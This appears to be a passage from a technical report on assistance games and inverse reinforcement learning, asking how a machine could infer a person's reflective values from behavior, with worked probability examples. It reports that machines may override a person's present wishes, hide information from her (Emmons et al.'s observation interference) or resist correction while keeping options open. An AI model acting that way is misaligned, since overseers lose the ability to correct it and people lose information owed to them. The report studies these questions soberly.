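The robot can avoid this mistake by predicting what she will actually do. Let πᴴ(aᴴ | s, z) be the probability that a person with psychology z takes action aᴴ in state s. The robot then looks for its best response to πᴴ, using z to predict her behavior and E(z) for the reward. According to *AssistanceZero*, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best response to a fixed human policy amounts to solving a POMDP. The problem therefore still has only one player, because the human's behavior is part of the robot's environment. In the reduction theorem, the problem has one player because the coordinator chooses rules for both the human and the robot.

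Suppose the robot has good evidence that 70% of people who make two staples have a θ* of 0.8, and that the rest have a θ* of 0.2. The mean θ* is then 0.62, which makes 90 paperclips worth 55.8, the even mix 50, and 90 staples 34.2. So when the robot sees the human make two staples, it responds by making 90 paperclips. Whether it should depends entirely on the 70% figure, which has to come from a model linking z to action.

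Like the older hidden-goal Markov decision process, this approach treats the human as part of the environment, so it can't represent her incentive to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues preferred to make her a player in CIRL for this reason. A fixed πᴴ can include the teaching habits people already have, but it can't show how they would change those habits for a particular robot.

### When the two players want different things

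People respond to how machines treat them, and the woman may notice that the robot keeps making paperclips when she makes staples. If she cares only about her present wants, she will try to stop it. By her present values, 90 paperclips are worth 18 and the even mix is worth 50. If the robot makes the even mix whenever she makes one of each, she can do that, losing 0.6 on her own two items and gaining 32 on the robot's.

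In the original game, a person with θ = 0.49 also made one of each, but she did it to show the robot her values, whereas this woman does it to hide hers. If the robot realizes this, it will stop assuming that making one of each reflects her values, and she may then try something else.

The human and the robot no longer share a payoff, because hers comes from the values she has now and the robot's comes from E(z). They have no single total to maximize, so the idea of an optimal pair of policies and the reduction theorem no longer apply. The most we can ask for is an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing policy alone, and an equilibrium can be bad for both.

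More information might not remove the conflict either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish their problem from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to motivate a worker with his own interests. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from a difference in information, because if we could describe the correct reward, we could program it in. With extrapolated values, Fred could learn that he would forgive Steve after long reflection and still want him dead today. Fred would then have the same information as the machine but want a different outcome from the one it pursues.

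### When neither player knows the reward

Some people would want the machine to serve their extrapolated values even though they don't know what those values are. In their case, the human and the machine again share a payoff, but neither knows θ*.

Models in which the human also has limited information come close to this case. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives both players an incomplete view of the world, though the human still observes θ. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies when a machine should wait for human approval, makes that assumption easy to isolate. Its state consists of the ordinary state of the world and θ, and the human's observation includes θ along with what she sees of the world. To model extrapolated values, we can keep θ* in the state and delete it from her observation.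 She then receives only clues to θ*, such as her feelings about a decision or the results of an afternoon's thought. The machine has its own clues, including records of her behavior and its calculations.

If she observes z and E is a definite calculation, she already has all the information she needs and lacks only the time to use it. The model still has to treat the answer to that unfinished calculation as an unseen fact about the world.

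The new game is a general Dec-POMDP. Both players collect private clues, so the coordinator must track their possible records, and the reduction theorem no longer applies. If the players could tell each other everything, the coordinator would see all the clues, and the number of hidden states would fall back to |S| times the number of candidates for θ*. The machine could perhaps report its calculations in full, but a person can't put everything she feels about her life into words.

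The machine may also end up knowing more about her values than she does, which can't happen in CIRL. Suppose that θ* is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Her gut feeling about which it is proves right 60% of the time, the machine's analysis proves right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

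If its analysis favors paperclips, the expected value of θ* is then about 0.71, and 90 paperclips are worth about 64, against 50 for the even mix. The machine therefore makes paperclips whether or not she agrees, so it has no reason to ask her. (Whether it should still let her overrule it is a separate problem.)

Emmons and colleagues found that giving the machine private information can also lead it to interfere with what the human observes. They define observation interference as an action that leaves the human with less information than another action with otherwise the same effects. They prove that even a machine that fully shares the human's goal must sometimes interfere, because its choice of what to hide can convey more important information to her. In their simulations, more private information gave the machine a stronger incentive to interfere. They also show that a Boltzmann-rational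 human can make more mistakes when she has complete information, so the machine may hide some of it to make her choice easier. Their private information is about the world, but in a general Dec-POMDP it could also be about the human's own values.

### "Money. Are you sure? Yes."

Armstrong gives an example of how much the assumption matters. An AI asks someone what he really wants, and he answers "money". It asks whether he is sure, and he says yes. If the AI assumes that he knows his true reward function, it will conclude that the function is money, because he gave that answer and then confirmed it. The AI then sets out to maximize his money, with disastrous results.

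Armstrong contrasts this with his own view, in which the man has only partial preferences and someone still has to synthesize his true reward function from them. On this view, the man's answer describes ordinary circumstances, where having more money usually helps. The AI would look for cases where money and the things he associates with it don't occur together. It might ask how he would feel if he were rich but couldn't buy anything and everyone despised him.

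Suppose, for illustration, that the AI starts with a 10% probability that the man values money above everything else. If he knows his own reward, he might answer "money" 95% of the time when that is true and 5% of the time when it isn't. His first answer then raises the probability to 68%, and his confirmation, if it is independent and equally reliable, raises it to 98%.

Now suppose he answers from a mental model of ordinary life. He would say "money" 95% of the time whether or not he would still want it in strange circumstances. The AI therefore can't learn from his answers which is true, and the probability stays at 10% however often it asks. A question about being rich and despised might change the probability, because people with different underlying values would answer it differently.

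A defender of CIRL could reply that a person who knows θ may still answer briefly or carelessly, and that the machine should allow for this. That would make the machine more cautious, but it would still assume that the man has the full answer and has failed to express it. He may never have considered life as a despised rich man, in which case he has no answer for the machine to retrieve. Armstrong accepts that the assumption is harmless in many situations and expects disaster only when someone pushes it to the extreme. Extrapolated values are an extreme case because E may consider circumstances far from anything the person has imagined.

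### A person who is still learning what she likes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) replaces the human who knows her reward with one who learns it by experience. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options, or "arms", whose average rewards are unknown. In each round of the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, and the robot sees her suggestion and chooses which arm to pull. Only the human sees the reward. One of the paper's examples is a robot helping someone who is trying out different ways to arrange her desk.

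If the human already knew which arm was best and suggested it more often than any other, the robot could pull the arm she had suggested most often and make only finitely many mistakes on average. Chan and colleagues prove that the same strategy can fail forever when she is still learning. Suppose she knows that one café is fairly good and has had one bad meal at another that is usually better. She keeps suggesting the first café, the robot keeps choosing it, and neither learns that the second is better.

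A better robot makes her try all the arms. If the arm she suggests most often is the one with the best average reward so far, the robot can occasionally pull each arm, less and less often, and otherwise follow her most common suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that the share of reward lost to bad choices then falls to zero.

The person who learns best alone isn't always the easiest to help. Suppose each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and someone stays with an arm after a 1 and switches to another at random after a 0. On her own, she never settles on the best arm. But the robot can always tell from her next suggestion which reward she just received, so it can learn as well as if it saw the rewards directly. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, she and the robot lost an average of 3.5 units of reward compared with always pulling the best arm, while the best unassisted strategy lost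 3.2.

Chan and colleagues also tested robots that wrongly assumed the human already knew the rewards. For four of five learning strategies, such a robot did worse than no robot. One simulated human chose the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. She gained 2.13 units with a robot that modeled her correctly and lost 3.95 with one that assumed she already knew which arm was best. The humans were all simulated and used simple strategies, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in real life.

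In the bandit, the robot's best response solves a POMDP whose hidden state contains θ and the human's internal state, much like the problem above in which the machine tracks z. But the bandit can't represent extrapolated values as it stands, because each pull gives the human a true sample of the reward, and real experience gives no such sample of θ*. If Fred kills Steve, his satisfaction or guilt won't measure what he would value after long reflection. We could instead treat each round of reflection as an arm pull that returns a noisy verdict, but this assumes that errors in reflection are random rather than systematic.

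Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) went further in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* by having the robot correct the human's judgment. They made the rewards observable and gave the robot a model of human risk aversion, which the robot uses to cancel the bias and choose more rationally. This resembles a very small extrapolation procedure, and it raises the old problem of deciding what counts as an error, since someone who is cautious with money might think it over carefully and stay cautious.

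### A reward that arrives later

A person might also reflect for a long time and then tell the machine what she has concluded. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) analyze a game like this in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their delayed specification game, the human does nothing until some random moment and then reveals the whole reward function. The machine can't learn anything about the reward function before then, and afterward it does what is best under that function.

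Before that moment, the machine has to balance two things. It wants states that score well on average over all the reward functions it considers possible, and it also wants to be able to pursue whichever one turns out to be true. If the human has the same chance p of revealing the answer at each step, the machine should act as though its reward in state s were

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)],

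with its discount factor γ reduced to (1 − p)γ. E here stands for an average over the possible reward functions and not for extrapolation. V*(s) is the most total reward that the machine could collect from s onward if it knew the true function.

Suppose a machine is looking after a meadow where it could build a factory that it could never remove. Under one candidate for θ*, each year with the factory is worth 1 and each year with the meadow is worth 0. Under the other, these values are reversed. The machine gives the first candidate a 60% probability, so it would build at once if it never expected to learn more. If it has a chance p of hearing the answer each year, it should wait as long as

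p > (1 − γ) / (2γ).

With γ at 0.95, the machine waits if p is above about 2.6%, or an average wait of less than 38 years. If the person's reflection is likely to take a thousand years, the machine builds the factory. It would wait that long only if γ were above about 0.998. Turner and colleagues make the general point that as the expected delay goes to infinity, the machine can't do better than maximize the average reward.

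The human in Turner and colleagues' model knows θ from the start and only delays saying it. Until she does, her silence carries no information about θ, so the machine would act the same way if she were still working it out. The more serious restriction is that nothing the machine does affects when she answers. Real reflection takes place in a world that the machine is changing, and it can go faster, slower or in a different direction as a result. They also warn that a machine that tries to keep its own options open may prevent people from correcting it.

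### What the human knows in recent work

Recent work has made assistance games larger and easier to solve, but the human still knows θ. In AssistanceZero, θ is the plan for a Minecraft house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human sees the plan. Working with a simulated human, the trained assistant built about 27% of the finished house and reduced the number of times the human had to place or break a block from 200 to 158.

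The assistant has trouble guessing the right house among 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, but the human still knows which one is right. Training also depends on the researchers knowing the answer. They draw each goal from a collection of real designs, so the program can score every block as right or wrong. To train an assistant on extrapolated values in the same way, they would need examples of people paired with their correct θ*, which nobody has.

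*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 conference paper, gives polynomial-time algorithms for its game with a changing θ. Their reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

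Extrapolated values would break two of the paper's assumptions, because the human couldn't observe θ* at the start of each round and the assistant couldn't observe the resulting reward at the end. The guarantee also requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. A moving base time would violate this requirement, because the assistant could influence later values of θ*. The paper shows that there are fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

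Lazarski and Fisac, also in 2026, rely even more on what the human knows. They design their block-stacking robot to expect her to choose moves with its learning in mind, which is meant to keep it from settling on the wrong shape. If each possible goal would lead her to choose a different move, the robot can infer the goal after one step. Lazarski and Fisac describe such a robot as corrigible because she can always steer it to the shape she wants, whatever its initial beliefs.

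A person can only steer in this way toward a goal that she knows. Chan and colleagues proved that if a robot learns only from a person's actions and has to find the best of N options with an error probability of at most f, her actions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For 1,024 options and a 10% chance of error, that is 8 bits. In the bandit, her observations must contain at least as much information. Someone who doesn't know her extrapolated values can still provide some of this information, because her actions come from z, which determines θ*. But she can't choose an action to tell the machine what θ* is, so the machine has to infer it from actions she took for other purposes.

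## Choosing an observation model: from behavior to extrapolated values

To learn someone's extrapolated values θ* from her everyday actions, a machine has to reason backward from her actions to her present psychology z, then forward from z to θ*. The Boltzmann formula omits the forward step because it assumes that she acts on the reward parameter itself. No published observation model appears to include both steps, but one follows from the definitions.

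### Two links

If the machine knew z completely, it would learn nothing more about θ* by watching her, since θ* = E(z) and it would only have to calculate E(z). Learning θ* wouldn't help it predict her actions either, so P(a | z, θ*) = P(a | z). Fred, for example, acts on the forgiveness he would reach after years of reflection only to the extent that something in his present psychology already inclines him toward it.

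A real machine doesn't know z, so it has to average over the psychologies that could lead to each θ*:

P(a | θ*) = Σ P(a | z) P(z | θ*),

with the sum over every z. (The formula omits the state of the world to keep it short.) The factor P(a | z) is the behavioral link, which gives the probability that a person with psychology z takes action a. By Bayes' rule, P(z | θ*) is proportional to P(z) P(θ* | z). The factor P(θ* | z) is the extrapolation link. If the machine can run E, this probability is 1 for one value of θ* and 0 for all others. If it can't, it has to estimate where reflection would lead.

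### Ann's evenings

Suppose Ann spends each evening either scrolling on her phone or practicing music. The machine starts with equal probabilities that she is inclined to scroll and that she is inclined to practice. It assumes that she scrolls with probability 0.9 if she is inclined to scroll and 0.3 if she is inclined to practice. It also assumes that, on reflection, she would favor practice with probability 0.6 if she is now inclined to scroll and 0.95 if inclined to practice. So before it observes her, its probability that she would favor practice on reflection is 0.775.

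One evening, she scrolls. The probability that she is inclined to scroll rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

and the probability that she would favor practice on reflection falls to

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69.

If she keeps scrolling nine evenings out of ten, the machine eventually becomes certain that she is inclined to scroll. Its estimate for practice then stays at 0.6 however long it watches.

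In an ordinary assistance game, the machine can treat each action as separate evidence about θ. Here, each of Ann's evenings is separate evidence about her inclination, and tells the machine about θ* only through that inclination. By the formula above, she scrolls with probability 0.53 if she would favor practice on reflection, and 0.83 if she wouldn't. A machine that applied these figures separately to each of ten evenings of scrolling would conclude that she had only a 4% chance of favoring practice. The correct answer is still 60%, because all ten evenings are evidence of the same inclination.

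Everything now depends on the assumed 0.6. If the machine had assumed 0.3 instead, its estimates would have been quite different:

| Assumed chance that a person inclined to scroll would favor practice on reflection | Estimate before watching Ann | After one evening of scrolling | After unlimited watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.46 | 0.3 |

If an assistant supports whichever activity she would be more likely to favor on reflection, then under one assumption it would encourage her to practice, but under the other it would let her scroll.

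The machine can't learn which assumption is right from Ann's choices. Both assumptions give a 60% chance that she scrolls on the first evening, and both give the same probability to every sequence of choices on later evenings. The disputed number is part of the extrapolation link, but her choices depend only on her inclination and the behavioral link. Watching a million people like her wouldn't help either. The machine would need another kind of evidence, such as what people say after they have had time to think.

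The example simplifies z. "Inclined to scroll" describes only a small part of Ann's psychology, so we have to assume separately that watching her evenings would teach the machine nothing about θ* beyond this inclination, and that could be false. Suppose 60% of people who are inclined to scroll feel uneasy about it, scroll on 85% of evenings, and would favor practice on reflection. The other 40% are content, scroll on 97.5% of evenings, and would still favor their phones on reflection. Together they still scroll on 90% of evenings, and 60% of them would still favor practice. But a machine that watched Ann for long enough could now tell which group she belonged to. It would then learn more about θ*, but only by assuming that uneasy people would favor practice, which it can't test by watching her evenings either.

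### Different explanations of the same behavior

Ann's inclination is easy to infer because it is little more than a summary of what she usually does. Extrapolation requires more information about her, including what she wants and which of her actions are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) gives a proof about this part of the problem. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner represents all her skill, biases and limitations, and turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives her action in every state. A pair (p, R) explains her policy π if p(R) = π.

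To make the machine's task as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong suppose that it already has perfect information about a person's policy π and her environment. Even then, it can't rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, a planner that ignores R and always produces π would fit her behavior. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible loss.

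The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a pair, and argue that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action that π prescribes gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and her planner takes the largest immediate reward.
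- She wants to avoid everything she does. Each action that π prescribes gives −1, every other action gives 0, and her planner takes the smallest immediate reward.

The absurd pairs are so simple because they can be built from any explanation of her behavior, even a sensible one. A program that outputs p and R needs only a few more instructions to apply p to R and output π, and a few more to turn π into any of the absurd pairs. So none of these pairs needs a program much longer than the shortest program that outputs an explanation of any kind.

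A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to state how large each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include details like this. It would also have to settle questions on which human judges disagree. For example, American and Indian observers explain the same behavior differently, and people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

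Suppose the sensible explanation takes 100 more bits to describe than an absurd one. If the machine halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, it will give the absurd explanation about 10³⁰ times the probability of the sensible one. Watching her for longer won't change this ratio, because both explanations predict everything she does.

Favoring simple explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If (p, R) explains her behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which both her reward and her planning are reversed. The second explanation is nearly as simple, because its program only has to flip two signs. If the machine considers only these two explanations and thinks them equally likely, the average reward of every outcome is zero, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

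The argument has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language that expresses a few basic operations briefly, which seems fair. Second, they only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. But the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that a general preference for simplicity can't identify what someone wants.

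They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which it can't derive from observation. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is making a mistake.

For extrapolated values, the definition of E can supply part of what is missing, as it does in Armstrong's and Ku's proposals. Once the builders have chosen E's rules, a machine with a complete record of someone's brain can apply them directly, without guessing which planner and reward function produced her behavior. A machine that sees only behavior still has to choose among psychologies that would produce the same actions, and E may return different values for each.

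### A prior needs a rule for updating

A common response to this problem is to give the machine a prior over human preferences and have it update that prior as it learns. Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that such a prior is of little use by itself, because almost all the difficulty is in how to update it. He calls the rule that connects facts about a person to her preferences a bridging law. CIRL's bridging law is that the human knows her true reward function and is noisily rational.

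A weaker version of this law is that she has only a noisy impression of her reward function. Armstrong rejects this too, because people's errors about what they want and how to get it aren't random noise. He accepts that a person "has an imperfect impression of their true reward function, and is biased". But the machine can't tell from this how her impression is imperfect, what her biases are, or who counts as the person if somebody has operated on her brain.

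Ann's evenings show why the prior isn't enough. The original machine starts with a 0.775 probability that she would favor practice on reflection. Suppose a second machine reverses the extrapolation link, perhaps on the assumption that many people practice only to please their parents. It gives people inclined to scroll a 0.95 chance of favoring practice on reflection, and people inclined to practice a 0.6 chance. Its prior for Ann is also 0.775. After Ann spends one evening scrolling, the first machine lowers its estimate to 0.69 and the second raises its estimate to 0.86.

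Armstrong's solution is a joint prior, which assigns probabilities to combinations of behavior and preferences instead of to preferences alone. In this report's notation, it is P(z) P(a | z) P(θ* | z). He regards choosing such a prior as essentially the same as choosing normative assumptions. The machine can then use ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but its builders have to specify how behavior relates to values at the start.

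In the comments, Rohin Shah agreed that a machine with the wrong bridging law would try to learn someone's preferences, learn the wrong ones and act on them. He and Armstrong disagreed about a separate problem, whether the machine would also try to change her behavior so that her apparent preferences were easier to satisfy.

### Watching more people

A machine might avoid such choices by collecting enough data. In 2019, a forum user suggested applying inverse reinforcement learning to everyone a machine meets and pooling the results. The user expected the estimated reward function to approximate humankind's extrapolated volition well enough as the number of observations grew. Researchers had already used the method to predict the movements of seabirds called streaked shearwaters, and the user saw no reason why it shouldn't work for people. The user argued that people don't need to have a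 reward function in their brains for this to work, as long as a neural network can approximate their behavior.

To test the suggestion, suppose half of a large population is inclined to scroll and half to practice, with the same probabilities as in Ann's case. They scroll on 60% of evenings overall. A machine that fits one Boltzmann model to all of them, with β set at 1, will estimate that scrolling is worth ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, more than practice. But by the original assumption, 77.5% of these people would favor practice on reflection. Observing another million people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

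Averaging over people cancels out mistakes in different directions. But if phones attract nearly everybody more than they would like on reflection, the average contains the same mistake. Pooled behavior could therefore fail to converge on extrapolated volition even with unlimited data, a failure the user had acknowledged was possible.

Paul Christiano objects more generally to learning a model of human error in this way. If the goal is to imitate people, a more accurate model is better. But to do better than people, the machine needs a model that separates the good parts of a decision from the bad, and accuracy alone doesn't provide that. He also suspects that a principled search for what the brain is optimizing would most likely arrive at something like reproductive success. That might explain why people behave as they do, but most people wouldn't accept it as a statement of their values.

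The user then reported a friend's objection. The friend had once bought peanut M&Ms without wanting them, and noticed only afterward. On another occasion in the same place, she was hungry and did want them. A record of her purchases alone would not distinguish the two occasions. The friend thought that finding humankind's extrapolated volition would be trivial if a machine could tell intentional actions from unintentional ones.

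That distinction would help with the M&Ms, and a record of her brain might provide it, but it wouldn't be enough to infer extrapolated values. Fred fully intends to kill Steve. Someone may deliberately choose a career and regret it once she understands what the work involves. Removing unintentional actions gives the machine a better picture of what people now mean to do, but it still has to work out what they would value after reflection.

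### Inferring what people believe

Builders can make more progress on mistakes that come from false beliefs. Fred's requests for the wrong box misled the earlier machine because it didn't model his beliefs. Suppose the machine now models where he thinks the diamond is. With β still at 2, he asks for box A with probability 0.88 if he prefers diamonds and thinks the diamond is in box A, or if he prefers empty boxes and thinks the diamond is in box B. In the other two cases, the probability is 0.12.

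If the machine considers Fred equally likely to believe that the diamond is in box A or that it isn't, the probability that he prefers diamonds stays at 90% no matter how often he makes his request. Suppose instead that the machine saw somebody tell Fred the diamond was in box A, and therefore assigns an 80% probability to his believing it. One request then raises the probability that he prefers diamonds to 96%. The request is useful evidence about what Fred wants only because the machine has separate evidence about what he believes.

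Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, developed a method for estimating a person's reward function together with her beliefs about how the robot works. Their example is a robot vacuum that cleans most floors but gets stuck on hardwood, which its owner doesn't know. When the robot sensibly avoids the hardwood living room, she gives it a low rating. If she thinks it is meant to clean one room at a time, she may give it a high rating when it gets stuck there and cleans some of the room. A method based on the assumption that she understood the robot would infer the wrong preferences from both ratings.

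In this method, the robot shows the person examples of its behavior, and she rates them. The program represents her reward function as a weighted sum of known features, and her belief about the robot as a set of probabilities for what each of its actions will do. It uses these to calculate how she thinks the robot should behave. It predicts her rating as the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that this ideal behavior gives to the robot's actual actions. For example, if the ideal behavior gives the robot's first action a probability of 0.9 and its second 0.4, the predicted rating is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 of the maximum, or 6 out of 10. The program then searches for the combinations of reward and belief that best explain all her ratings.

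Gong and Zhang tested this on a simulated grid of 49 squares, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated people had false beliefs about the robot's controls, such as thinking that up and down were swapped. They also ran a user study in which the robot's appearance misled real people about what it could do. The method recovered people's preferences better than earlier methods, and methods that ignored false beliefs could infer the opposite of what someone wanted.

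The method avoids Mindermann and Armstrong's result by assuming that the person judges sensibly given her beliefs, that her ratings follow the formula, and that the programmer has chosen the right features. These assumptions are strong, but reasonable for someone rating a vacuum cleaner. The method also does a small part of extrapolation, since it finds what she would want from the robot if she knew how it worked. However, it cannot represent the possibility that new facts would change her underlying values as well as her view of how to serve them.

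### What choices can identify

Economists have long studied a similar problem in a field called dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences and beliefs from a series of choices, such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this work with its counterpart in machine learning. They ask what an observer could learn from knowing the exact probability of every choice in every state. Under the Boltzmann formula with β set at 1, the answer is

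ln[P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

If Ann scrolls on 90% of evenings, scrolling is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than practice. This figure includes everything she expects to follow from each choice, so the observer can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from tonight's pleasure and how much from her beliefs about the future.

An observer who wants to recover rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together has far more unknowns than data. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with ten states and two actions, where the person's choice probabilities provide only ten known values. The observer has to make up the difference with assumptions.

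Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They also usually assume a discount factor. They can then recover the rewards if the rewards follow a formula with few enough unknowns, or if they already know the reward for one action, called an anchor, in every state. In a study of people reading serialized fiction, for example, the researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on.

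Choosing the wrong anchor can cause errors that never show up in the data. Suppose a woman avoids walking in the rain because it makes her ill. An economist chooses staying at home as the anchor and gives it a reward of zero whether she is well or ill, which assumes that being ill doesn't matter to her. The model can still fit her behavior perfectly by assigning a negative reward to walking in the rain. If a new medicine then prevented the illness, she would start walking in the rain, but the model would still predict that she stays at home.

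Rawat and Rust also point out that an observer can always set the reward for each of a person's choices to the logarithm of the probability that she makes it. This reward fits her behavior perfectly and makes it optimal. It resembles the absurd explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does.

Observers can infer more about a person's rewards if they see that person choose in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that choices in two environments determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The proof assumes that the planner, meaning the relation between rewards and choices, is known. Mindermann and Armstrong's problem arises when both the planner and the rewards are unknown, and more environments don't necessarily solve it.

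Sometimes the observer knows the reward and can work out the beliefs instead. Researchers studying professional tennis players assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By also placing some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could estimate how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. This approach doesn't suit extrapolated values, because it starts from a known reward, and the reward is what the machine is trying to find.

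These methods can still be useful for learning what people want now. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Some predictions also hold under every reward function that fits the data, so an observer can make them without knowing which one is true.

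But all these results concern the behavioral link. Even if they let the machine identify Ann's present rewards and beliefs exactly, it would still need E to calculate what she would value on reflection. Rational expectations could also do harm here, because an economist who assumes that Fred knows the diamond's location rules out the mistake that extrapolation should correct.

### When the model is slightly wrong

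No observation model will describe people exactly, so builders need to know how much damage a small error can do. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examined this for several standard models. They asked whether a program with unlimited data but the wrong model of how rewards lead to behavior would still learn a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

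They found that a program that assumes perfect rationality can't safely tolerate any error in the model. With the Boltzmann model, the program can tolerate some error and still identify the best policies, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. For the program to rank all policies correctly, the person has to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, but the program can be wrong about β. β still matters when data is limited, as in the block-stacking task, where the robot saw a single move.

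Neither kind of robustness helps much with extrapolated values. If Ann scrolls on 90% of evenings, a machine using the Boltzmann model infers that scrolling is best for her. The model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people usually do what is best by the values the machine is trying to learn, and Ann might usually do the wrong thing by her extrapolated values.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models could guarantee that the program would identify the best policies if it had the wrong discount factor or was wrong about the consequences of actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that even a tiny error of either kind can lead to a badly wrong reward function, although they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct result. The paper measures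 the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies in the same way and 1 if their rankings are opposite. However small the error, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, at which the two functions are almost unrelated.

A machine that assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge how much a person values a future benefit. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a reward of 1 today and some benefit in 50 years, and her true annual discount factor is 0.95. The benefit must be worth 1/0.95⁵⁰, or about 13, to her when it arrives. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer a value of 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194.

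They also showed that a tiny change in someone's behavior can be consistent with a complete reversal of her reward function. This may be less serious in practice than it sounds. Suppose two people choose between tea and coffee, with β at 1. One values tea 0.004 more than coffee and chooses tea 50.1% of the time, and the other values coffee 0.004 more and chooses tea 49.9% of the time. The distance between their reward functions is 1 because the measure ignores how strong a preference is. But if a machine confused these two people, either of them would lose very little by their present values.

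Both results describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that a program might avoid some of these errors by considering a narrower range of reward functions, provided the range includes the true one. In their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also note the experimental finding in *Human irrationality* that a more accurate model of behavior can reduce the error in the inferred reward. Improving the psychological model is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody can prove that a nearly correct model is safe.

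By contrast, errors in the extrapolation link have a limited effect. The machine estimates what Ann would favor on reflection by taking a weighted average of the figures it assumed for each inclination, so if the 0.6 is wrong by 0.1, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.1. Watching her won't correct or magnify the error.

An error about z has a less predictable effect because E can magnify it. Suppose E compares Ann's wish to become a musician with her wish to relax and extrapolates from whichever is stronger. If the strengths are 0.51 and 0.49, she ends up devoted to music, and if they are reversed, she ends up content with her phone. A machine that could measure each wish only to within 0.05 would have a fairly accurate picture of her present psychology but could not predict which outcome E would produce.

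## Gathering evidence about extrapolated values

However long the machine watches Ann scroll on her phone, its probability that she would favor practicing music on reflection ends at 0.6 under one assumption and 0.3 under the other. Suppose she now remarks that she wishes she practiced. The machine assumes that she would say this with probability 0.8 if her extrapolated values θ* favor practice, and 0.3 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the first estimate rises to

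(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8,

and the second rises from 0.3 to 0.53. Under either assumption, an assistant that supports whichever activity she would more likely favor on reflection would now encourage her to practice. But somebody also had to assume the 0.8 and the 0.3.

People give many other clues to what they would value on reflection. They answer hypothetical questions, regret things, call one value wiser than another and change their minds. A machine that uses these clues needs a way to combine them with each other and with evidence from ordinary choices.

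### A common format for feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* proposes treating every kind of feedback as a choice. The robot needs to know which options the person had and needs a grounding function that maps each option to something the robot might do. An option is worth as much as the robot behavior it maps to, and the person chooses among the options according to the Boltzmann formula.

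For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead. Switching it off maps to the robot standing still from then on, and doing nothing maps to the robot finishing its planned path. The robot can infer that standing still is probably better than finishing the path. The instruction "avoid the rug" maps to all the paths that miss the rug. The format also covers traces of past behavior. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and nobody has ever stepped on it, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose.

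If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative. In the paper's simulations, the robot did best when it asked for demonstrations first and comparisons between two behaviors later.

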